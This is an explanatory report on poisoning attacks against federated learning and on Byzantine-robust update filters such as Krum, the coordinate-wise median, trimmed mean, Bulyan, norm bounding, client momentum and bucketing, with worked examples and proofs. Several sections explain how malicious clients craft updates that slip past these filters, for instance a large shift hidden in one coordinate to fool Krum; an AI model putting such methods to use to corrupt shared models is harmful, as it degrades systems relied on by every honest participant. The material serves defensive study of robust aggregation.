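# Availability attacks on federated learning and how they pass update filters

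## Federated learning and attacks on its accuracy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model locally and sends back only the changes, which a central server merges. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to collect. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, remains the standard example, and *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes recent work on it. Apple also uses federated learning for speech recognition, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

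Every participant in federated learning influences the shared model, so a participant who sends harmful updates can make it worse for everyone. The server's operator cannot inspect the training data to find out who did it. Operators can install update filters, which discard or dampen suspicious updates, but attackers can then look for the most harmful update that a filter will still let through.

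### One round of training

The basic recipe is federated averaging, which comes from the same 2016 paper. The model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, and d often runs into the millions. A client is any device or organisation that trains on its own data and reports to the server. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks n clients from those available. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
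2. The server sends each of them the current model, w.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. After one or more passes over its data, client i has its own version of the model, wᵢ.
4. The client sends the server its update, uᵢ = wᵢ − w. This is a vector of d numbers, one for each parameter.
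5. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the model.

If client i holds sᵢ examples, and the clients in the round hold S examples between them, the new model is

w_new = w + (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ) / S

A client with 200 examples therefore counts twice as much as a client with 100. (The original paper averages the models wᵢ instead of the differences, which gives the same result.) The formula that combines n updates into one is called the aggregation rule. This one is a plain average when all clients hold the same amount of data. The server then starts the next round with the new model.

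The training examples are used only in step 3, on the client's own machine, so the server never receives them. However, McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of a gradient can reveal exactly which words someone typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

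This privacy weakens security. The server receives an update of d numbers from each client, honest or dishonest, and cannot repeat the client's calculation or check that the data behind the update exist.

### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

The effect of one dishonest client depends on the type of federated learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them. The server typically picks 50 to 5,000 for each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each phone will probably take part at most once, so a single malicious phone among ten million may never be selected. In cross-silo learning, the clients are between two and about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks. Normally all of them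 take part in every round, so a single malicious hospital among ten can attack each time.

In both settings the clients' data differ. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is a separate random draw from the same source. Client data are usually non-IID, and Avent and colleagues list several ways in which this happens:

- Some labels occur only in some places. Photos of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos.
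- The same label can look different. Parked cars have snow on them in some regions and never in others.
- The same input can deserve different labels, as when two people would finish a sentence differently.
- People who write the same words slant their letters differently.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

Most experiments simulate only uneven labels. Researchers split an ordinary dataset so that one simulated client might get mostly examples labeled 3 or 7 and another mostly 1s. Real data probably combine uneven labels with the other kinds of difference between clients, and Avent and colleagues called the proportions an open question.

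Non-IID data make attacks harder to filter out because honest updates also differ from one another. A client with kangaroo photos, for example, pulls the model in a direction that few others do, so it may look like an attacker to the server. A filter strict enough to remove every unusual update will remove that client's too, but a looser one can let malicious updates through.

### One client against an average

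Without a filter, an attacker doesn't need to disguise its updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client can set the average to any value it chooses.

Suppose ten clients with equally much data take part, and consider just one parameter. The nine honest clients send updates that add up to 9, or about 1 each. The attacker wants the average to be −5. The ten updates must then add up to −50, so the attacker sends −59. In general, to make the average equal a chosen vector U, the last client sends

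uₙ = nU − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ₋₁)

This works for all d parameters at once, because the average treats each one separately. Weighting the clients does not prevent it, since an attacker with a small weight can send a proportionally larger vector. The proof covers every rule that sums the updates with fixed, non-zero weights. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but only if it knew which client was the attacker.

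An attacker needs to know what the others sent to hit U exactly, but not to wreck the model. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) attack the plain average by multiplying a harmful update by an enormous constant, such as 10²⁰, which makes the honest updates negligible.

In a round of a thousand clients, a single malicious client has to send an update about a thousand units away from the rest to move the average by one unit. Such an update is conspicuous, and filters look for this difference to identify malicious updates.

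Blanchard and colleagues call the dishonest client "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a participant that may output anything, through malice or malfunction, so much of the literature calls update filters "Byzantine-robust" aggregation rules.

### Availability attacks and other kinds of poisoning

Attacks on a model's training are called poisoning attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes them by what the attacker wants. Availability attacks disrupt other people's use of a system, and the poisoning version degrades the model on all inputs. Integrity attacks make the model produce particular errors that suit the attacker. Targeted poisoning causes such errors on a small number of chosen inputs, while backdoor poisoning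 causes them on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attacks on federated learning in more detail, by whether the attack targets availability or integrity, whether it affects all inputs or only some, and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The two schemes compare as follows for the attacks covered in this report.

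| Attack | Inputs the model gets wrong | Vassilev and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability, or "untargeted" | Any ordinary input | Availability | Availability |
| Targeted | A few chosen inputs or classes | Integrity | Either |
| Semantic backdoor | Inputs with some natural property, such as cars with stripes behind them | Integrity | Either |
| Artificial backdoor | Any input to which someone has added the trigger | Integrity | Integrity |

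The schemes part ways in the middle rows. For Shejwalkar and colleagues, an attack violates availability if legitimate users with unaltered inputs lose service, and someone whose perfectly normal photo of a car comes back as "bird" has lost service. Both schemes agree about the first row, which is the subject here. (NIST's availability category also takes in energy-latency attacks, which slow down a finished model and have nothing to do with training.)

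The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is less sharp in practice than in the table. As Avent and colleagues point out, an attack that targets one feature of the data is in effect untargeted if every test input has that feature.

### Why a few points might matter

An availability attack can succeed by lowering a model's accuracy by only a few percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of an attack that reduces a model's accuracy at recognising handwritten characters from 85% to between 78% and 82%. They think this loss is serious because it affects most users and every kind of input, and a competitor could gain from it. It may also go unnoticed, because the owner of a new application usually has no reliable benchmark to show that 85% was possible and will assume that 80% is the best the method can do.

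An availability attack can go unnoticed if the poisoned model is still better than the one it replaces. Before a release, developers can usually compare the two by testing the new model on clients that took no part in the training and running it alongside the old model. These tests would catch a new model that is worse than its predecessor, but not a poisoned model with 80% accuracy that replaces one with 76%, when clean training would have reached 85%. Vassilev and colleagues seem to contradict this when they describe availability poisoning as usually detectable, because anyone who monitors accuracy and similar measures will see them fall, but they have large falls in mind.

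The worry about undetected attacks is reasonable for small losses of accuracy but weak for large ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue from the lack of benchmarks and do not cite a case in which an owner was fooled.

### Four questions about the attacker

Claims about attacks and filters mean little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do and know. Threat models differ between studies mainly in how many clients the attacker controls, whether it writes updates itself or only corrupts data, whether it sees the honest updates, and whether it knows the filter.

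The number of malicious clients in a round, m, is easy to confuse with the attacker's share of all clients. In cross-silo learning, every client takes part, so the share determines m. In cross-device learning, the server samples clients, so m can vary between rounds. If an attacker controls 1% of a million phones and the server picks 100 at random, m is 1 on average, but it is 0 in about 37% of rounds. Malicious clients may be hijacked devices or fake ones, and studies normally let them coordinate. Researchers disagree about what share is realistic, a question covered in the discussion of re-tests at realistic scale.

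In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples on a client and lets the ordinary software compute the update. The simplest method is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker relabels every example of class y as 9 − y, so that threes become sixes. In model poisoning, the attacker skips the training and writes the d numbers of the update directly.

Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, since the attacker can always send whatever update the corrupted data would have produced. Data poisoning generally can't produce every update that a model poisoner can send. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a slope of 50, but a model poisoner can send 50 anyway. But model poisoning requires breaking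 into the device and its software, while data poisoning may only require feeding a phone bad examples. An attacker may therefore be able to poison the data of many more clients than it could fully control.

The server sends the current model to every client it picks, so an attacker that controls one of those clients can read the model. Honest clients send their updates only to the server. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker reads all of these updates before choosing its own. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider that impractical and assume the attacker has only the clean data on the clients it controls. It can use that data to compute what honest updates would look like and estimate their average and spread. The estimate is likely to be less accurate when the clients' data differ more. An attacker that only poisons training data may not even see the model. Raj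 P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that an attacker can begin with very little information and gain nearly complete access during training.

An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a particular filter. Studies often assume that the attacker knows which filter is in use, and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume this even for the two kinds of attacker they consider realistic. The assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in security that a defence should hold up even when the enemy knows how it works. Some real attackers will know less, but testing a filter only against attackers who are unaware of it is an easy test.

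### Measuring the damage

Attack impact, the usual measure, is the model's accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy under the attack, in percentage points. If clean training reaches 85% and training under attack reaches 80%, the impact is 5 points. This can sound milder than it is, since the share of wrong answers has risen by a third, from 15% to 20%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate attack impact from the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. An attack that ruins a model after its accuracy has peaked would therefore score close to zero, which is misleading unless the owner kept a copy from the best round. Filters can also lower accuracy themselves by throwing out honest updates. If both runs use the same filter, that loss cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, so the attack impact can be very small even when the filter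 leaves the owner with a poor model.

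## Proofs of what update filters guarantee

Most of the 2017 and 2018 papers that introduced the classic update filters prove theorems about them. Under these theorems, a filter's output stays close to what the honest clients alone would have produced, provided that the honest updates satisfy certain conditions and at most m of the n clients are malicious. This guarantee covers every possible attack, which no experiment can establish, but it no longer applies if any of the conditions fails.

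### Five rules and seven updates

Suppose a model has a single parameter and seven clients take part in a round. Five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. Two malicious clients each send −10. The honest updates average 1.02, and a good filter should produce a value close to that. The plain average of all seven is −2.13, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values the clients sent for that parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2b. In the example, the median is 0.9. With b = 2, the trimmed mean is 0.87, which is a little low because the server dropped the honest 1.1 and 1.4 along with the two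 −10s.

Both rules work because any malicious value that survives must lie between two honest ones, provided that malicious clients are a minority and b is at least m. The attackers would therefore gain nothing by sending −1,000 instead of −10. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to guess an upper limit for m.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Each update gets a score:

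s(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − m − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

Here ‖u‖ is the length, or norm, of the vector u, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its d numbers. Krum outputs only the update with the lowest score. In the example, three neighbours count towards each update's score. The update 0.9 has a score of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, just below the 0.11 of its neighbour 1.0, so Krum picks 0.9. Each −10 has one identical neighbour at distance zero, but the other two are more than 10 away, so its score is about 233.

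Krum counts only each update's nearest neighbours because two attackers can exploit a rule that counts all the updates. If one attacker sends −100 and the other sends −15.8, the second value is the average of all seven updates. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so a server that minimised this total would choose −15.8.

Multi-Krum averages the c updates with the lowest scores. With c = 5, it keeps exactly the honest updates in the example and outputs 1.02.

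Norm bounding limits the length of each update and makes no comparison between clients. The server sets a bound M and either discards longer updates or clips them, which means shrinking them to length M. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gives the formula for clipping, in which each uᵢ becomes

uᵢ / max(1, ‖uᵢ‖/M)

before the server combines the updates. Discarding and clipping are equivalent against an attacker who knows M, since that attacker will keep within the bound anyway. With M = 1.5, the two malicious updates count as −1.5 each and the average is 0.30. That is well short of 1.02 but has the right sign.

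Choosing M is harder than it looks. A good bound is close to the length of an honest update, according to *RoFL* (2021), but a server that estimates this by averaging the lengths of all updates lets a few huge ones push the bound up. In the example the average length is 3.59, and clipping there gives −0.30. The median length is 1.1, which gives 0.37. (Both of these papers deal with backdoors, but clipping works the same way here.)

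### What the theorems promise

Krum's theorem is about direction. Blanchard and colleagues assume that each honest client sends a gradient, and that these gradients are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient g. If n is greater than 2m + 2, and

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

then Krum's average output makes an angle of less than 90° with g, so that a small enough step tends to reduce the model's error. In this condition σ is the typical deviation of an honest gradient in one coordinate, √d · σ is therefore its typical deviation overall, and η is a number that depends on n and m.

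The hard case in the proof is when Krum picks a malicious update, which must then have a score at least as low as every honest update's. An honest update's score is based on its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, which leaves out m + 1 other updates. At most m of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as any of the neighbours. Every distance in an honest update's score, even one to a malicious neighbour, is therefore no larger than some distance between two honest updates. This limits how far away a malicious update can be if Krum picks it.

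Blanchard and colleagues proved resilience only for a version of Multi-Krum that picks updates one at a time and recomputes the scores after each pick. They left the simpler version, which computes the scores once, as an open problem. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, announced a proof that Multi-Krum is resilient in the same sense as Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) has a proof for a variant that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any malicious minority. (In the example, the Krum form of this variant picks 1.0 instead of 0.9.) Yet Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present their own proof as the first that Multi-Krum is robust. That claim seems too strong, though they do give new bounds on how robust it is.

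Those bounds use a scale from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, which allows a comparison between most of these rules. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if, whatever the clients send,

‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ κ × honest variance

where the honest variance is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. It is 0.054 in the example. The median misses the honest mean by 0.12, which gives a ratio of 0.27, and the trimmed mean has a ratio of 0.44. The plain average has a ratio of 185, and since attackers can make that as large as they like, no κ exists for it.

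The ratio r = m/(n − 2m) is close to zero when attackers are few. Leaving out numerical constants, Allouah and colleagues find that κ is 1 + r for Krum, (1 + r)² for the median and r(1 + r) for the trimmed mean. With few attackers, the trimmed mean's error almost vanishes, but Krum's remains about as large as the spread of the honest updates, because Krum outputs a single client's update, which differs from the mean even when nobody attacks.

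Yin and colleagues prove something more ambitious, a limit on how far the finished model ends up from the best possible one. Let each client hold s examples and let α = m/n be the malicious share. The trimmed mean's error is then of order

α/√s + 1/√(ns)

The first term is the damage the attackers can do, and the second is the ordinary statistical error of learning from ns examples. The median's error has an extra 1/s term, which matters if clients hold little data. However, the median's theorem only assumes that the honest gradients have bounded variance and skewness, while the trimmed mean's theorem needs extreme values in those gradients to be exponentially rare.

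No algorithm can achieve a better error rate than this if the loss (the error that training minimises) is strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point and at least a fixed amount of curvature in every direction. If a smooth loss is convex but not strongly convex, it can have flat stretches, and Yin and colleagues instead prove a limit on how far the finished model's loss lies above the lowest possible one. For a smooth loss that is not convex, they prove only that the gradient becomes small at some point during training.

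Yin and colleagues also tested their rules on handwritten digits with 40 simulated clients, two of which flipped their labels but did not try to get around the filter. Accuracy with a plain average fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, but the median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

Norm bounding has a simpler guarantee, which follows from arithmetic. In one round, m malicious clients can contribute at most mM/n to the average. This bound holds for any model and data, but the contributions can add up over multiple rounds.

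### One wrong coordinate in a million

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) showed that Krum is vulnerable because it relies on total distance. In a model with many parameters, two updates can be close overall and still differ greatly in one coordinate.

Suppose honest updates deviate from their mean by about σ in each of d coordinates, so the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². If an attacker sends the honest mean with x added to one coordinate, the squared distance from this update to an honest one is about dσ² + x². As long as x is at most √d · σ, the malicious update is at least as close to the honest updates as they are to each other. With a million parameters and σ = 0.01, the attacker can add 10 to one parameter's update, a thousand times the normal deviation. If Krum selects that update, it passes on the 10 unchanged.

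The median and the trimmed mean would drop the 10, because they look at each coordinate separately. But they have the opposite weakness, since an attacker can push every coordinate by a small fraction of σ, and over d coordinates these errors add up to a distance √d times as large as the error in one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the honest updates' variance is bounded in every direction. Under that assumption, the error of both rules can be √d times the best achievable error.

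The 2018 paper's remedy is Bulyan, which combines the two approaches:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly. Each time it moves the winner into a selection, until the selection holds n − 2m updates.
2. For each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4m values closest to it.

Malicious updates may well pass step 1, but they are a minority of the selected updates. The median in step 2 therefore lies among honest values, and the server drops a coordinate that is off by 10. Bulyan provably reduces the attacker's leeway in any one coordinate by a factor of √d, from 10 to about 0.01 in the example.

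Bulyan requires n to be at least 4m + 3, so that enough updates remain for each run of Krum and honest values form a majority in step 2. With two malicious clients, this means at least eleven participants, so Bulyan's guarantee does not apply to the seven updates above. This is a serious limitation in cross-silo learning, where a round might consist of ten hospitals.

| Rule | Output in the example | Clients needed if m are malicious | Malicious hospitals allowed among ten |
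|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.90 | More than 2m | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | More than 2m | 4 |
| Krum | 0.90 | More than 2m + 2 | 3 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.02 | More than 2m + 2 | 3 |
| Bulyan | Not applicable | At least 4m + 3 | 1 |
| Norm bounding, M = 1.5 | 0.30 | No minimum | No fixed limit |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call Krum's guarantee weak resilience and Bulyan's strong resilience. They thought weak resilience might be enough in practice, because finding the most harmful update that a filter accepts could take 10²⁰ operations per round for a model with a billion parameters. That estimate assumes the attacker wants a very precise solution, but later attackers settled for approximations that take little computation, as the sections on simulated attacks describe.

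### Conditions that real training breaks

All the proofs from 2017 and 2018 assume that honest updates are drawn from one distribution. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which introduced an attack on these filters, notes that the whole field made this assumption at the time. The assumption fails when clients' data are non-IID, and Krum may then train the model on the data of whichever client is most typical.

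Allouah and colleagues replace the assumption with a weaker one. They let the honest clients' gradients differ, but only so far that their average squared distance from the honest mean is at most G². After T rounds with a filter of coefficient κ, the squared length of the model's gradient is at most

4κG² + K/T

where K depends on the starting model and on how smooth the loss is. The second term shrinks as training goes on, but the first does not. If all clients have the same data, G is zero and the floor disappears. Otherwise some error may remain however long training lasts, and the section on what no update filter can prevent explains why no filter can remove it entirely.

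A filter with a smaller κ lowers the floor. Allouah and colleagues reduce κ with nearest neighbour mixing. Before filtering, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − m nearest updates, counting the update itself. In the example, mixing turns each honest update into 1.02 and each −10 into −3.48. The median of the mixed values is 1.02, which equals the honest mean. Attackers who send less obvious values will do more damage, but mixing still reduces κ to the order of m/n for the median and Krum.

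The optimal error rate of the trimmed mean does not apply to deep networks, because their losses are not convex, let alone strongly convex. The proof that training with Krum converges also requires a loss with three continuous derivatives, which rules out networks built from the popular ReLU function, since it has a kink at zero. Krum's condition on noise is also bound to fail eventually, because g shrinks towards zero as the model approaches an optimum, while the differences between honest batches usually remain.

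The theorems also assume a simpler procedure than federated averaging. Each client sends a single gradient, whereas in federated averaging clients such as phones take many training steps before sending an update, and the differences between their models can grow with every step.

Finally, the proofs take for granted that m stays below the limit in every round. In cross-device learning, m varies from round to round and may exceed it. If an attacker controlled 20% of a large population and the server picked 50 clients at random, Bulyan could tolerate 11 malicious ones. The average would be 10, yet about 29% of rounds would exceed the limit. (For an attacker with 1% of the clients, this would practically never happen.)

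### What "of order" leaves out

A statement that an error is "of order α/√s" leaves out constant factors, and sometimes much more. The number η in Krum's condition is

η = √( 2 · ( n − m + (m(n − m − 2) + m²(n − m − 1)) / (n − 2m − 2) ) )

With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, η is about 21, so the theorem applies only while honest gradients typically differ from g by less than 1/21 of its length. Larger batches reduce this noise, but even on the optimistic assumption that a single example's gradient differs from g by g's full length, each client needs more than 430 examples per batch. With no malicious clients, η is still 14, so much of the constant must come from the method of proof rather than from anything an attacker can do. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) still uses the same constant.

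The omissions are larger for the median. Yin and colleagues leave the number of parameters out of their headline rates, as they say openly, and refer readers to the full theorems. There the median comes with this condition:

α + √( d · log(…) / (n(1 − α)) ) + 0.47 · S/√s < 1/2

S is the skewness of the gradients. The middle term alone must be less than a half, so n has to be more than four times d, even if the logarithm is only 1. A model with a million parameters would need over four million clients in every round, but servers typically pick at most 5,000, so the theorem doesn't cover any deep network that people train with federated learning.

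The trimmed mean does not need that condition, but its error bound contains a factor of d, the number of parameters. If each client has 10,000 examples and the server trims a tenth of the values at each end, the attackers' term is roughly 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001. For a model with a million parameters, multiplying by d raises it to 1,000. The bound is still valid, but it is so large that this proof can't show whether the trimmed mean works well.

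Coefficients such as κ avoid the dependence on d, but researchers often know them only roughly. Bareilles and colleagues show that earlier values were loose, although their authors had described them as tight. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the new bounds put Krum's κ between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 updates. Because these ranges overlap, the bounds do not show which rule is safer in the worst case, although experiments mostly favour Multi-Krum.

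A filter can satisfy its guarantee with a κ of about 3 and still reverse the direction of the step. In one of Bareilles and colleagues' examples, applied here to ten clients, three honest clients send −1, four honest clients send 0 and three attackers send 0.99. Multi-Krum averages the seven updates with the lowest scores. The attackers' updates are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps the attackers' updates and drops the −1s. The output is 0.42, while the honest mean is −0.43.

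### Convergence to a bad model

Most convergence theorems for non-convex losses guarantee only that training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, or a point where it is small. Many bad models meet this condition as well as good ones. For example, a network with a hidden layer and all its weights set to zero gives every class the same score. If the training data contain equally many examples of each class, its gradient is exactly zero, but with ten classes its accuracy is only 10%.

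Researchers settle for proving convergence to stationary points because they can rarely prove more. Finding the lowest point of a non-convex loss is NP-hard in general, and Blanchard and colleagues call it hopeless to prove that training reaches even a local minimum, with or without attackers. For Krum, they prove that the model reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η · √d · σ, which they describe as "almost flat". This region can be large when η is large.

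Without an attacker, training tends to find good models for reasons that these proofs do not capture, and an attacker can interfere with this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-dimensional landscape. Two honest updates point towards a deep valley and differ only within a plane. A malicious update partly agrees with them but also points out of the plane, towards a shallow valley nearby. Because the filter allows some disagreement, it may accept the malicious update, and training then converges to the shallow valley, which still satisfies the theorem. In d dimensions, the attacker has more room to do this, by a factor of √d. Bulyan removes that extra room, but a small push in a consistent direction may still be enough to change where training ends. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr conclude from their own attacks that convergence guarantees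 are not enough to protect federated learning from poisoning.

Even a low loss on the honest clients' training data would not guarantee accuracy on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) points out that earlier analyses of robust aggregation concentrated on training loss and overlooked the gap between it and the loss on new data. Researchers usually study this gap using uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. If that change is never more than ε, the expected gap is at most ε too, and *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) proves that this still holds when some clients are malicious. But attackers can make training less stable, and the 2025 paper finds that model poisoning can widen the gap more than data poisoning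 can.

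## Proofs of what no update filter can prevent

Some theorems set an upper limit on the damage attackers can do when the server uses a particular filter. Others show that attackers can always do some damage, whichever filter the server uses. Most proofs of this second kind describe two situations in which the server receives the same updates but should respond differently, so any response will be wrong in at least one of them.

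### Remembering who sent what

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan use only the current round's updates. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that attackers can stop every such rule from converging to the best model. This holds even if the honest clients' data are IID and the loss is strongly convex, conditions that should be easy for a filter.

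Suppose that 100 clients take part and the model has one parameter. In a typical round, 95 clients send 0 and five send 20. This could happen in two ways:

- All the clients are honest. One batch in twenty contains a rare kind of example, and a client that draws such a batch sends 20. The right average is 1.
- Thirty clients are malicious. The honest clients always send 0, and about five of the attackers send 20 each round. The right average is 0.

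A server that sees only the values cannot tell these cases apart, so its output will be at least 0.5 away from the right average in one of them. Waiting doesn't help, because the later rounds look the same too. (The attackers need thirty clients, not five, because the number of 20s varies by chance in the honest case and they have to copy that variation. The proof gives thirty attackers at least an even chance of keeping this up for 600 rounds.)

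In general, the model's loss stays above its lowest possible value by at least order ασ²/μ. Here α is the fraction of clients that are malicious, m/n, σ² is the variance of an honest client's gradient, and μ is the curvature of the loss, so the gap is larger when the loss is flatter. Storing old updates does not reduce this gap unless the server also records who sent them.

Biases like this are hard to notice because they are small compared with the noise in a single gradient. But a bias in a constant direction accumulates over time as the noise mostly cancels out. Over 100 rounds, random errors of size 1 add up to about 10, while a steady bias of 0.3 adds up to 30.

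The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is client momentum. Each client keeps a running average vᵢ of its own gradients gᵢ and sends that to the server:

vᵢ ← βvᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

With β = 0.99, this averages roughly the last 100 gradients. If all the clients in the example are honest, each eventually sends about 1, give or take 0.3. In the other case, the 70 honest clients all send 0, and the 30 attackers cannot make the two cases look alike, whatever they send. Even the median now gives roughly the right answer in both cases.

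Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum works with any filter whose squared error in a round is at most a constant times α times the spread of the honest updates. Over T rounds, the average squared length of the model's gradient is then of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + α) )

This shrinks to zero as training goes on, but the attackers' part, α, does not shrink when more clients join. The steps must also be smaller than usual because old gradients were computed on an earlier version of the model.

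Momentum helps only if the same clients are malicious in every round. If the malicious clients can change between rounds, the impossibility result applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that servers register participants in advance. This is easy with ten hospitals, but in cross-device learning a phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average.

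### Eight clients against two

Momentum removes the noise in each client's gradients, but it cannot remove lasting differences between the clients' data.

Suppose that ten clients train a model with one parameter. Eight of them have data for which the best value is 0, and the other two have data for which it is 1. Each client's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value. If everyone is honest, the best value for the group is 0.2, but if the two are malicious, the best value for the honest clients is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses is off by at least 0.1 in one of them. Using updates from earlier rounds doesn't help, because the two clients behave identically in every round whether they are honest or malicious.

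Knowing that exactly two clients are malicious doesn't help either. The attackers might be two of the eight, which would leave six honest clients that prefer 0 and two that prefer 1. The right answer would then be 0.25, and the unavoidable error rises to 0.125.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a general lower bound. If the honest clients' gradients may differ from their mean by an average squared distance of up to G², no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of αG². The bound holds for any number of rounds and any amount of computing power. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a sharper version:

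¼ · m/(n − 2m) · G²

With two attackers among the ten clients, G² is 0.1875 and the formula gives 0.0156, which is exactly 0.125².

This explains why training with a filter of robustness coefficient κ can stall at an error proportional to κG². When Allouah and colleagues introduced the coefficient, they showed that no filter can have a κ below m/(n − 2m). For a filter that achieved this minimum, the best proven guarantee would be four times the lower bound, so better proofs could tighten it by at most a factor of four.

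### When less than half is too many

A fixed limit G² on the differences between clients is unrealistic even for simple models. For example, suppose one client's gradient is always equal to the parameter θ and another's is always 0, which can happen in ordinary linear regression. Their average squared distance from the mean is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues therefore let the differences grow with the honest clients' mean gradient g, up to

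G² + B²‖g‖²

With this assumption, the breakdown point falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), which is 1/3 if B² is 1 and 1/4 if B² is 2. Once the malicious share reaches that level, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error.

An example with four clients shows why. Two honest clients have almost flat losses, so their updates are close to zero whatever the parameter's value, and they have practically no influence on the outcome. The third client's updates pull the parameter toward 0, and the fourth's pull it toward some distant value z. One of these two clients is malicious, but the server cannot tell which. Since z can be arbitrarily far from 0, the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. The differences between the honest clients correspond to a B² of about 2, and the single attacker makes up a quarter of the clients.

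Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding examples of only one digit. Four filters, each combined with nearest neighbour mixing, failed when more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This is consistent with a low breakdown point, but the experiment cannot rule out that a better filter would have worked.

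The lower bound disappears if G is zero, that is, if a single model is ideal for every honest client. Very large networks may come close because they can fit almost any training data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then converge fully despite attackers, but their proof requires B² to be less than 1/(60cα), where c is a constant that depends on the filter. With a tenth of the clients malicious and c equal to 1, B² would have to be below 0.17. Allouah and colleagues need only κB² < 1, but they assume that clients compute each gradient on all their data. Neither result helps when clients' data conflict, as when two people would finish the same sentence differently, because no single prediction is ideal for both.

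### Mixing updates before filtering

Some filters do much worse on non-IID data than these limits require. If six honest clients send 1 and five send −1, the average is 0.09, but the median and Krum output 1 or −1. Two methods reduce this avoidable error by averaging some of the updates before filtering.

The first, bucketing, comes from the same paper as the lower bound. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s, and applies the filter to the buckets' averages. With buckets of two, more than half of the pairs in the example typically contain a 1 and a −1, so they average 0.

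In tests on handwritten digits with no attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues gave the clients different digits and made some digits much rarer than others. The median reached an accuracy of only 80.4%, and bucketing raised this to 95.6%. They also tried an attack called mimic, in which all the malicious clients copy one honest client, giving its data too much weight. With 5 malicious clients among 25, Krum's accuracy was 37.3% without bucketing and 53.2% with it. Both were much worse than the 92.7% reached under this attack by a plain average, which has no filter.

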